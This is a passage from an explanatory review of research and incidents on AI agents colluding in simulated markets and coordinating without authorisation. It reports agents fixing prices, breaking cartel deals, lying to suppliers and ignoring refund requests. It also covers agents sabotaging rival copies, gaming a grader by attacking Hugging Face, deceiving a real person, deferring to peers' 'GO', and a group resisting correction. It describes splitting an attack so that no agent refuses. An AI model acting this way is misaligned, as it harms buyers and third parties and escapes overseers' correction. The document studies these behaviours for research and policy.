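Mixing models did not reliably bring prices down. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50. Both cut their prices over the first 30 rounds or so and hardly reacted to anything after that, so markets with Gemini tended to settle at a higher price. Two GPT sellers were enough to stop almost any market from settling, because they kept adjusting their prices and their rivals kept responding.

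Only the market with one of each model was nearly competitive on average. Lee made seven comparisons between mixed and unmixed markets, and with that many, some differences can look large by chance. After a correction for this, none of the seven differences was statistically significant on the main test, though the difference for the market with one of each model was significant on a second test.

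The seller that kept the price high did not earn the most. When Gemini competed with DeepSeek, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek charged 1.79, and DeepSeek's profit was much higher. When a rival undercut them after round 30, Gemini sellers lowered their price in the next round only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers 18%. Lee compares this to price leadership among human firms, where the leader sets a high price and the followers take its customers by charging slightly less. A regulator looking for the firm whose agent raised prices would find one that had gained relatively little.

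These sellers mostly fail the narrower test for collusion, because DeepSeek undercut its rivals and kept the extra profit for the rest of the run. A more capable agent might detect this and undercut further, which would end the high prices.

### Dividing up products

Sellers can also avoid competing by selling different products. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, tested this in a Cournot market with two firms and two products. The price of each product is 100 minus half the total output. In the main version, the first firm can make product A for 40 a unit and product B for 50, and the second firm has the opposite costs.

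If both firms compete in both products, each earns about 1,444 a round. If each makes only its cheaper product and acts as a monopolist, it earns 1,800. A firm that resumed making the other's product could earn an extra 200 in the first round, before the other responded. Under the stability condition, a discount factor of at least 0.36 prevents this, compared with 0.5 in the earlier pricing example.

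In one run with GPT-4.1, each firm became the only producer of one product, and consumer surplus (the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they paid) fell to 73% of its competitive level. A full monopoly in both products would have cut it to 67%. Lin and colleagues found that many of the six models they tested divided the products, but only a few restricted output enough to harm buyers. Firms often have good business reasons to specialise in what they make most cheaply, so the division alone is weak evidence of collusion. But efficiency can hardly explain why GPT-4.1 firms still divided the market when their costs differed by only 1.

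Lin and colleagues point out that firms never returned to a product they had given up, and infer that the agents understood that returning would provoke retaliation. That may be true, but since no firm returned, there was no retaliation to observe. The agents also saw only the last 15 rounds of data. A firm that had left a product 15 rounds earlier would see no record of having sold it, unless its notes mentioned it, and might never have considered going back.

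Mixing models doesn't seem to prevent this kind of collusion either. According to Lee, the *Institutional AI* study paired models from OpenAI, Google and xAI in the same kind of market and found that mixed pairs colluded about as much as matching ones.

### Prompts that improve themselves

Developers increasingly let one AI model rewrite another's prompt to improve its results. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, applied this to two sellers in a market like Fish and colleagues', except that buyers' sensitivity to price gradually changed. Both sellers received the same strategic advice, which started out blank. After each set of simulated markets, another language model read the complete records and revised the advice. Tian told that model not to turn the advice into a secret channel between the sellers.

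After three revisions, the advice to sellers was to keep a stable discount relative to each other and avoid charging identical prices. Total profit had hardly changed, but prices were steadier, and each seller's profit was closer to its share of the monopoly outcome (p = 0.03). The agents behaved similarly in markets that were not used to write the advice.

The experiment shows how a firm could end up with collusive instructions that no employee wrote. But one adviser read both firms' records and gave both the same advice, which made it much easier for the sellers to collude. Rivals that shared a pricing consultant might be in this position, but firms that optimised their prompts separately might each get advice to undercut the other.

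### Strategy, imitation or obedience

The agents are capable of some strategic reasoning. GPT-4 found the monopoly price from sales data alone. Keppo and colleagues gave DeepSeek the demand formula for a two-seller market, using unusual numbers so that it couldn't rely on a remembered answer. DeepSeek came within 5% of the correct competitive price in 88 of 100 attempts. Lin and colleagues chose a market with several products partly because textbooks and papers discuss such markets less.

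But agents can also give strategic reasons for choices that make no strategic sense. In 4 of Lee's 20 runs with Gemini alone, all four sellers opened at 3.00 and stayed there. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium that nobody had reason to leave. On the scale used for the two-seller market, each was earning about 3 a round. Any one of them could have earned about 54 in the next round by cutting its price to 1.80. Even if the others had retaliated by competing forever, it would still have earned about 8 a round, more than it earned by staying at 3.00.

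These agents seem to have learned in training that stability is good and price wars are bad, and to have applied that lesson without checking the profits. Researchers can't yet reliably trace a model's behaviour to particular training documents, so they don't know whether the lesson came from economics textbooks, business writing or something else. Fish and colleagues raise the possibility that future models will learn how to collude from published papers and court cases about algorithmic collusion.

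The wording of a prompt also matters, as the two prompts and the auctions showed, and it can have effects that the person who wrote it doesn't expect. A careful shopkeeper might ask the model whether it would collude. When the researchers asked GPT-4 this through ChatGPT in 2024, it said it would not.

These explanations are compatible. Plausibly, training gives each model a default approach to competition, the prompt strengthens or weakens it, and the model's reasoning determines how well it adapts to its market. If so, better reasoning might prevent mistakes like the price of 3.00 but make the sellers better at colluding. It might also lead them to exploit passive rivals, as DeepSeek did with Gemini. The experiments so far don't show which effect would be larger.

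### Newer models and real markets

The models in these experiments range from GPT-4, released in 2023, to the cheapest models of September 2026, and none was among the most capable in late 2026. The best evidence that the original finding still holds comes from February 2026, when Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 set to reason at length. With the profit prompt, its sellers charged 1.79 on average and had a profit gain of about 0.43. Their profits were still far above the competitive level, though lower than the near-monopoly profits GPT-4 earned with the same prompt.

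The results don't show a steady decline, and they vary even within the GPT-5 family. GPT-5.2 settled about halfway to the monopoly price, GPT-5-mini overshot that price when its prompt called for patience, and GPT-5-nano never settled. The experiments also differed in their prompts, reasoning settings and number of sellers, so they don't isolate the effect of the model. Lee expects the ranking of models to change within months. A firm or regulator that wants to know how a particular model behaves will have to test it with the prompt and settings the firm uses.

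All the pricing experiments use essentially the same demand formula. Buyers see every price at once and respond immediately. No new seller enters when profits are high, and no seller runs out of stock. In a real market, high profits might attract a competitor that undercuts everyone, and a large customer might negotiate a discount. On the other hand, agents that can send each other messages may find it easier to collude.

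The way firms deploy the models may matter as much as demand. In most of these experiments, the model sets a new price every round after reading a long history that includes its rivals' prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* notes that calling a language model for every price is expensive, and cites work in which deploying the model differently reduced or broke up collusion. Keppo and colleagues needed two or three days to compute a single run of 1,000 rounds. A shop with thousands of products might instead ask a model to write a pricing rule and review it once a week, so the results for agents that react every round may not apply to that shop.

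## Simulated businesses in which the agents can negotiate

Messages don't change the stability condition, because the immediate gain from undercutting a rival and the later loss are the same whether or not the sellers have talked. But messages let sellers agree on a price directly, whereas the agents in most of the pricing experiments could settle on one only by watching each other.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a Bertrand game in which three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. The agents began to collude almost immediately when the researchers gave them a private channel, and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. In the first round, one agent pointed out that they all paid 10, so a price war "just burns everyone's margin". It also offered to coordinate "who covers which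 niches", which would have divided the market as well as fixing the price.

Eight sellers are a lot for a cartel. With identical products, they would need a discount factor of at least 0.875 to hold the monopoly price, so the agents' quick agreement doesn't show that they could have kept to it for long.

The researchers then removed all direct communication, and the agents matched each other's prices to the penny using a public listings board. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching prices are weak evidence by themselves. Sellers with equal costs and similar products would also charge the same price under competition, though it would be lower. Anthropic doesn't report the prices or the number of runs, so readers can't calculate a profit gain. A public board does make collusion easier in theory, because every seller sees a price cut immediately.

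### Talk that didn't raise profits

In *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs* (2026), Neves and Bussmann, two researchers at Brazil's competition authority, found that talking benefited the sellers much less. Each of the two sellers has a cost of 2 per unit and sales of 1,400 − 200 × (own price) + 100 × (rival's price). The competitive price is 6, which earns each seller 3,200 a round, and the monopoly price is 8, which earns each 3,600. The researchers tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash with prompts in English and Portuguese, and Sabiá-3, a model from the Brazilian company Maritaca AI, in Portuguese. All the agents below had prompts encouraging them to explore prices actively. The profit gains are calculated from the average profits in the paper.

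| Model and language | Median prices without messages | Median prices with messages | Profit gain without messages | Profit gain with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, English | 7.30 and 7.30 | 6.79 and 6.82 | 0.43 | −0.29 |
| Gemini, Portuguese | 8.30 and 8.30 | 4.95 and 5.44 | 0.89 | −1.18 |
| Sabiá-3, Portuguese | 7.01 and 8.90 | 7.02 and 7.21 | 0.28 | −0.25 |

When the agents could exchange messages, all three pairs earned less than they would have under competition. Two of the pairs earned less even though their median prices were above the competitive level, because prices varied so much that sellers were often far from a profitable price. The averages also include the roughly 150 rounds these agents took to settle.

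Neves and Bussmann write that prices exceeded the competitive level in every scenario, and that Gemini did better in Portuguese than in English when the agents could talk. Their figures for that comparison include low prices that contradict both statements, and the sales figures in the appendix are consistent with those prices. Neves and Bussmann also discuss only one representative run per setting, so the differences between languages could be chance. For example, without messages and with a neutral prompt, Gemini's agents priced above 6 in 68% of rounds in English and 98% in Portuguese, but it would take many more runs to show that language caused the difference.

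The conversations are more informative than the prices. In round 17, one English-speaking Gemini agent asked the other whether it had considered price collusion. They agreed to raise prices by 0.05 to 0.10 in the next round and to allow a deviation of up to 0.15 if the seller explained it afterwards. In later rounds they repeatedly ruled out "explicit collusion" while discussing how to raise prices together. In round 119, one suggested looking for a way to coordinate "without raising any red flags".

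The researchers think this caution explains why the agents took so long to settle. Another possible reason is that the agents kept renegotiating small increases, whereas Anthropic's agents agreed on a minimum price, which is easier to follow and to check. The two experiments also used different models and prompts, so they don't show which difference mattered. The Gemini agents' messages would have given a regulator good evidence of an attempt to fix prices, whether or not the attempt made money.

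### The Vending-Bench Arena

*Vending-Bench 2*, from the San Francisco start-up Andon Labs, is a longer and messier test. A model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It has to find and negotiate with suppliers, keep the machine stocked, set prices and answer complaints. Its score is its bank balance at the end. One run can take 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site.

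In the Arena version, several models run vending machines at the same location and can email each other, trade goods and send money. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) notes that customers there almost always choose the cheapest option, so a small price cut can win most of the sales.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, played the Arena games of July 2026. Their machines stood side by side on a busy tourist street in San Francisco. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, the agents knew their rivals were AI systems but not which models they were, because all of them used human pseudonyms. The agents could complain to a management team, which accepted complaints but never acted on them.

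In one game, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15 a bottle. The bottles cost $1.50 wholesale, and Sol argued that everyone would profit. Once the others had agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day Opus 5 also charged $2.14. Sol then complained to management about Opus 5 and asked them to intervene, fine it or disqualify it.

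A calculation shows why Sol's price cut was tempting. Suppose the three machines together sell 90 bottles a day, and the cheapest machine gets every sale. If all three charge $2.15, each earns $19.50 a day. A seller that cuts its price to $2.14 earns $57.60 a day until the others respond. If they only match the cut, each seller then earns $19.20 a day, so the cheat gains $38.10 on the first day and loses $0.30 a day afterwards. The losses would take 127 days to cancel the gain, so matching a price cut protects the other sellers' sales but barely punishes the seller that cheated.

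Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. It tried to divide the market by product type, and it agreed to minimum prices while planning to undercut them on its most profitable items. It also began selling stock wholesale to its rivals, offered discounts only to those that kept to its preferred retail prices, and threatened a price war if they refused. Across the games, it broke 11 agreements, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi K3.

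Opus 5 broke promises in the Arena but still finished behind Sol. TechFeed reports final balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. Some press reports, including one in Vending Times, give $11,182 as Opus 5's result against these rivals, but that was its average when it ran a machine alone.

### What betrayal does for buyers and overseers

Distrust can weaken a cartel, because a seller that expects its rivals to cheat has less reason to keep its own price up and may refuse to make an agreement at all. The agents in the Arena also knew the game would end after a year, which gave them a reason to cheat near the end and to expect their rivals to do the same.

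But a broken agreement helps buyers only to the extent that it lowers the price. When Sol and Opus 5 lowered their price from $2.15 to $2.14, it was still 43% above the wholesale cost. If rivals only match a cheat's price, the agreement can fail while buyers still pay nearly the cartel price. The number of broken agreements is therefore a poor measure of harm to buyers, and the July reports give few prices that would help to measure it.

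Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Although the agents could communicate, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, so none could exploit the others and their rewards fell sharply. Copies of a model that think alike might collude easily but then all break the agreement in the same round.

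Sol complained to management that Opus 5 had undercut a price that Sol itself had proposed and had been the first to undercut. The complaint looks like the reports that leniency programmes are meant to encourage, but management would have been enforcing the cartel if it had fined Opus 5. An overseer who rewards reports therefore has to check what the reported agent did and whether it harmed anyone the overseer is supposed to protect.

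Opus 5 was no more loyal to anyone else. It lied to its suppliers about having cheaper offers to push their prices down. It never lied directly to customers, but it deliberately ignored complaints from those who were owed refunds. It also planned to install a second machine, although its task was to run only one. An overseer may find it easy to recruit an informer that cheats its partners whenever that is profitable, but such an agent may also cheat the overseer when that is more profitable.

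### Training as a cause

Anthropic has linked this kind of conduct in its models to training on running businesses and training to resist hostile agents. It removed both for Claude Opus 4.8, and collusion and deception became somewhat less common in that model, as they should have if the explanation is right.

The evidence comes from several rounds of testing. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports the results for Opus 4.6, the earliest model discussed below. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* covers the model that followed Opus 4.8, and Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives the results from September 2026.

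| Claude model | Agreements with rivals | Other conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Formed a cartel that raised bottled water to $3 | Sent rivals to expensive suppliers, then denied it |
| Opus 4.8 | Fixed prices, but less often than earlier models | Andon Labs found no deception or power-seeking |
| Fable 5 | The only one of three models to initiate collusion in its Arena test | Lied to a supplier and planned to make a rival dependent on it |
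| Opus 5 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six games | Invented supplier offers and ignored refund requests |
| Opus 5.5 | Rejected collusion about 30 times and never took part | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

Removing the training coincided with a large drop in deception, but price-fixing continued. In one run, Opus 4.8 agreed to a rival's proposal, raised the price of its main drinks by about 34%, and later noted that "the collusion held perfectly". It also threatened rivals with a price war if they didn't return to the agreed prices. So business training can't be the only source of cartel behaviour. The pricing experiments with GPT-4 suggest that other sources include ordinary text, from which a model can learn that price wars are bad, and instructions to maximise profit.

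The comparison is also harder to interpret than it seems, because Opus 4.8 was much worse at running the business. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and accepted supplier prices about twice as high. One would expect this from a model with less training to resist hostile agents, but poor negotiating might also explain why it formed fewer cartels. Opus 4.8 did much better when Andon Labs set it to reason less. The company hypothesizes that very long reasoning made the model lose track of earlier events more often, which might also have affected its dealings with rivals.

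Training an agent to resist hostile agents is sensible when some of its suppliers are frauds, but the agent may learn to treat everyone it deals with as an opponent, including a customer with a valid complaint. That would explain why lying to suppliers, cheating rivals and refusing refunds often appear together, though nobody has tested this explanation directly.

Opus 5.5 deceived its suppliers but didn't collude. It considered collusion many times and turned it down, so a lack of skill can't explain its restraint. In one email to a supplier, it multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as what its previous distributor had charged. Its two rivals in the September games, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, didn't collude either, but both lied to suppliers. A developer that trains a model not to fix prices shouldn't assume that the model is now honest in general.

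The September agents formed no cartel, yet their average final balances added up to about $26,600, compared with about $17,600 for the three models in July. GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094 and Grok 4.7 $7,930. The July and September models were different, so this doesn't prove that collusion lost money. But a high balance in the Arena isn't evidence of a cartel, since an agent can also earn more by buying cheaply and keeping its machine full.

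### Markets without courts or reputations

Human businesses face penalties that these agents did not. Anthropic observes that AI agents start trading with no reputation to protect, can't take a dispute to court, and deal with others who don't remember them. In the Arena, a seller that fixes prices pays no fine, and one that ignores a refund request saves money without losing the customer, who won't remember it. A real firm that behaved as Opus 5 did might lose customers and suppliers and be successfully sued.

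However, a reputation wouldn't necessarily make collusion less likely. If sellers could look up how Opus 5 had behaved in earlier games, they might refuse to make agreements with it. But they could also find partners that had kept their promises and form more stable cartels with them. The agents' pseudonyms prevented both. Buyers would benefit more clearly if customers could remember how sellers had treated them, because a seller that treated people badly could lose business.

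The agents also often know that they are in a simulation. Opus 4.8 wondered whether collusion was "something I'd get reported for", then reasoned that the simulation allowed sellers to coordinate prices by message, and went ahead. A model that regards the Arena as a game may lie and collude there as a person might bluff at poker. According to Inc. Russia, the researchers acknowledge that the models knew about the simulation and that the results are closer to individual observations than a sound basis for ranking models. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, replies that people can usually tell a game from real life, but nobody has yet shown that current models can.

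Petersson's reply is a good reason to take the conduct seriously, but it doesn't show how often an agent would collude in a real market. The Arena is better evidence of what agents can do. Without being told to form a cartel, they can propose a price, persuade rivals to accept it, notice when somebody cheats and threaten to retaliate. TechFeed also reports that Anthropic had said Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models. A model can apparently do well on a developer's general tests and still deceive others when it runs a business in competition with them.

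The agents' reasons for refusing to collude may matter more than how often they refused. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, said that ethics mattered more than short-term gains from collusion. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 seemed to refuse out of fear of the consequences. In one case it called collusion "risky and probably against the rules". An agent that refuses for this reason might behave well in a market with an active regulator, but collude once it concluded that nobody was checking. Andon Labs could test this by having the Arena's management act on some of the complaints it receives.

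## Agents at work: sanctioned teams and unauthorised coordination

The agents in the Arena worked for rival businesses. Developers now also run teams of agents that share a principal, divide up a job and communicate as they work. Developers run many other agents that are supposed to work alone, but in the summer of 2026 some of these found ways to communicate with each other.

### A forum for forty-five agents

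Anthropic tested whether agents find more security flaws in software when they can communicate. It gave 45 agents running on Claude Mythos Preview the same instruction to search 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual computer and access to a shared forum. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which were new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic also ran agents that couldn't communicate and assigned each to a different section of the code.

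The team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, the chunks of text in which a model reads and writes. The independent agents found 21 flaws using 6.5 million. The team therefore found about 10 flaws per million tokens, compared with 3 for the independent agents. This gap probably overstates the forum's benefit, because the independent agents had instructions to search only each project's core directories, and about half of the team's flaws lay elsewhere. Anthropic judges the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw within the core directories, though the rounded totals suggest the team may have kept a modest advantage there, at about 5 flaws per million tokens to 3.

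A likely reason for the similar results is that one agent can find a flaw in a piece of code just by reading that piece, as Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation points out. A message about another file adds little. The team's larger advantage was its freedom to look wherever flaws seemed easiest to find, and Anthropic didn't report a test of independent agents with the same freedom. Those agents might have done as well, or they might all have searched the same place. In another Anthropic experiment, 30 agents started work at the same moment and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. A forum at least lets agents see what others have already taken on.

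The two methods mostly found different flaws, with only 12 in common. The team missed 9 of the 21 that the independent agents found, despite using four times as many tokens. Anthropic expects teams to outperform independent agents in future, because the agents on the forum built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw.

### Work that has to fit together

If one agent misses a flaw, the others can carry on. The fantasy game mentioned earlier was harder, because each agent's code had to work with everyone else's. A proposed change took effect only when an agent merged it into the shared code. Anthropic ran swarms of 10 to 80 agents for 12 hours each. The share of changes that the agents merged fell as the swarms grew, most steeply for the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, these models proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively but completed few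 of them.

When two changes to the same file conflict, an agent has to reconcile them. The number of pairs of agents whose work might clash rises from 45 with ten agents to 3,160 with 80. The older models tended to abandon a conflicting change instead of fixing it. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but largely by avoiding shared files, and the typical agent wrote nearly all of the code in its own files. Only Sonnet 5 shared files extensively and still merged most of its work. Telling the agents which teams to form, or appointing one of them chief executive, made little difference, and all the games they built were bad.

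### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Anthropic also studied agents whose users want incompatible things. It gave three copies of the same model one program and told each copy to rewrite it in a different programming language. None knew about the other two at first. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage them, for example by disabling their accounts or shutting down their programs.

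Each model played 120 episodes of up to four hours. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, in which all three agents agreed on how to settle the matter. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or were never settled. In many of the episodes that ended well, the agents apologised, removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked a human to intervene.

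The 98% figure makes Mythos 5 look somewhat better than it was, because in some of its episodes one agent first won by force and only later reversed the lock-out and made peace. Anthropic also notes that more capable models can use force faster.

A truce doesn't always return the decision to a human, either. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents settled whose instructions to follow by holding a tournament to see which programming language performed best, without consulting any of their users. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The other two conceded, and so gave up what their own users had asked for. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) argues that deciding whose instructions take precedence is partly a question of governance, which engineers can't settle by technical means alone.

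### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into software through a particular flaw. It launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help in a shared software service, and other agents soon found it. The fullest outside account was written by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that by 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

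The agents mainly wanted to know how OpenAI would mark their work. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without doing it as intended. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and believed that an automated marker would also check their method. They hoped to find clues about this marker in data held by Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's version of the test did not check their method. The attack gained the agents nothing, because they could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

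METR thinks the group nevertheless achieved things that a single agent probably couldn't have. An agent normally learns nothing about how its work is marked, because its run ends when it submits. On the board, agents near the end of their budgets volunteered for experiments that might ruin their own tasks but would give the others information. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others recruited volunteers. The agents also invented mailboxes, a veto on risky actions and, after one accidentally impersonated another, a way to sign messages. These are much the same skills that Dafoe and colleagues hope to develop in cooperative AI, but here the agents used them for a purpose the overseer had forbidden.

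Unlike the members of a cartel, these agents usually had little to gain by cheating each other. One agent's pass didn't prevent another's, and everyone could freely copy a discovery. METR noticed no free-riding. Agents were more self-interested about the dangerous experiments, where helping the group could put their own tasks at risk. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment deleted its own version minutes before submitting, because it judged the risk too high. Another agent promised to take part in a risky test, then tried to put it off for two hours. It apparently gave in after a peer urged it to honour the commitment.

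### Who refused, and who reported

Anderson had seen no evidence by 26 August 2026 that any agent tried to report or stop the swarm. METR's report, published the same day, supports him on reporting. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. Some thought reporting wasn't their task. Others saw no way to do it and didn't look for one. Some treated the message board itself as the authority to report to.

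OpenAI's evidence gives less support to the claim that no agent tried to stop the others. Some agents called the attack unethical and refused to join, and OpenAI says some took "destructive actions" to stop a transfer of private data. They were a small minority. Among the agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

These counts rely on GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis of the transcripts, because METR had too many to read by hand. About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model. METR caught the model making mistakes and uncritically adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. METR didn't catch it lying, but can't rule this out.

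### The UK institute's findings

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, reported a smaller case. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge in July 2026. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the open internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent created fake identities to pressure a real person into accepting malicious code, but the person refused.

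One agent also posted public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge. It left behind accounts with instructions for reusing them, and later agents found and used the accounts. AISI does not describe a division of labour like the one on OpenAI's message board, but the case shows that agents can help each other across separate runs by leaving resources where others will find them.

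AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules. AISI also doesn't know to what extent the agents thought the scenario was fictional. The rate of 10 runs in 122 therefore can't be used to estimate how often this would happen in ordinary use.

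### Deference, reward-seeking and shared context

OpenAI believes its agents learned to communicate without permission because it had trained them to work in teams. It teaches its models to delegate work to other agents and exchange information through an official tool. In rare cases, agents without the tool improvised a channel during training, and the training reinforced this behaviour. According to OpenAI's technical report, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant during one training run, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they shouldn't have, rose sharply. The main model in the incident had also been in training while agents were using an earlier message board on the same service, so it may have learned about this channel in particular.

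Training the agents for teamwork may also have taught them to defer to each other. One agent hesitated because its instructions didn't authorise it to attack Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead.

The agents may instead have been trying to pass the test by any means. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents that were allowed to reason more were also more likely to join in. METR had an AI model classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The model found that 97 wanted information about the marker or access to it, and 21 mentioned helping peers or the group. An agent could have several reasons, and METR didn't check the classifications closely.

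Reward-seeking explains the choice of target well, but not why an agent would sacrifice its own task for the others. Some of the volunteers had concluded that they were going to fail anyway, so they had little to lose, but they still gained nothing by volunteering.

Anderson emphasises that most of the agents were copies of one model, stuck on similar tasks, and that an agent was unlikely to discover the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The 1,200 agents on it were therefore an unrepresentative fraction of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. This could explain the lack of informers even if there was no pact of silence. Once on the board, each agent could also see the others continuing. One acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, but continued on the grounds that the task was impossible and there were "peers doing it".

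All three influences could have been at work, but they call for different remedies. If agents defer too readily, developers can train them to distrust instructions from peers, which OpenAI says it is doing. If they are chasing reward, removing impossible tasks would help. If similar agents go wrong together, Anderson's advice to use monitors from a different family of models makes more sense. An experiment could separate these causes by changing one thing at a time, such as using a model with no team training, giving the agents solvable tasks, or adding another company's model to the board. METR's investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI's retrospective analysis didn't make these comparisons.

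### Why correctable agents can form an uncorrectable group

An agent is corrigible if it lets authorised humans correct it, modify it or shut it down. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* distinguishes this from being submissive, which means following anyone's instructions. The agent that obeyed "GO" was submissive. Anderson cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that a group of agents can be incorrigible even when every agent in it is corrigible.

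Suppose ten agents are following a bad plan. Each obeys any correction from the overseer, so it would pass a test of corrigibility on its own, but it later checks what the other nine are doing and goes along with the majority. If the overseer corrects four of them, each of the four sees six peers on the old plan and three on the new one, and switches back. The overseer could correct agents one at a time forever without changing what the group does. Correcting six at once would work, because each of the six would see five peers on the new plan and four on the old one, and the remaining four agents would then follow the majority.

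Agents can also hand over their work. The agent that started OpenAI's message board passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger budget. If an overseer had ordered the first agent to stop, it could have complied fully and the project would still have continued. Agents had also replaced an earlier board within about two days, after OpenAI erased it in early July while rebuilding the software service following an outage. The managers in charge hadn't grasped that board's importance. Nobody had told the agents to stop coordinating, so these events don't directly test their corrigibility, but they suggest that an overseer may need to deal with the shared channel and all the agents together.

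Safeguards that rely on an agent refusing harmful tasks can also fail when the work is divided among several agents. In 2025, a hacking group used Claude for espionage by splitting the work into innocent-looking pieces and giving them to different agents, so an agent could help with the attack without seeing anything it would normally refuse to do.

Whether an agent seeks supervision may depend on the other agents it faces. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) models two agents that can always ask a human for supervision. In one version, an agent has to defend itself against an adversary, and the paper derives what the agent must believe about the game and the human's rationality to remain corrigible. A developer who tests the agent without an adversary could therefore get a misleading result.

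### Whether open cooperation gets more done

A team can do worse than one well-informed agent. In another Anthropic test, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent pointed to the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models only 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Groups went wrong when agents kept private information to themselves or gave way to the apparent consensus. For decisions like these, a principal who can give one agent all the facts may therefore be better off without a team.

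Agents that share a limited resource have more need to talk. When Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate, the agents flooded it with requests. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents could agree on rules, though it says success would depend on the model and its instructions.

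The Hugging Face incident does not show that agents cooperate better when nobody has arranged it. The swarm organised hundreds of agents, while Anthropic's official teams struggled to build a playable game, but the swarm chose its own projects and METR identified its achievements afterwards. The swarm also wasted a great deal of effort and, by its overseer's standard, produced nothing of value. A fair comparison, which none of these cases provides, would give the same agents the same task, some with an official channel and some with only an improvised one, and measure the useful work per token.

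They also don't show whether the agents would have cooperated with OpenAI on better terms. In the earlier comparison, an agent weighs its share of a coalition's gains against the overseer's offer. These agents seldom tried to hide from humans, so they spent little effort on secrecy, and OpenAI had offered them nothing for reporting. OpenAI now plans to reward models that recognise a broken task and ask for clarification or stop safely. This would give a stuck agent a legitimate way to succeed, but OpenAI hasn't shown that an agent would take it while hundreds of others were urging it to carry on.

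## Real markets: field studies, court cases and new rules

Researchers studying a real market usually don't know which software each seller runs or what the competitive price would be, as they would in a simulation. Firms rarely announce that they have bought pricing software, and those that buy it may differ from other firms in ways that also affect their prices. Some of the best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, because a government office collects their prices.

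### Petrol stations in Germany

Since August 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change in real time to the Market Transparency Unit for Fuels, which passes them on to websites, phone apps and car navigation systems. The government wanted to help drivers find cheap petrol and was worried about tacit collusion. But the same data let each station's software detect every price cut by a rival, and Stigler thought a cartel's central difficulty was that its members could cut prices secretly.

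Pricing software that learns from past results became widely available to German gas stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) estimated its effect on margins, the difference between retail and wholesale prices. They had no list of the stations that used the software, so they identified likely users by looking for sudden changes in how each station set its prices.

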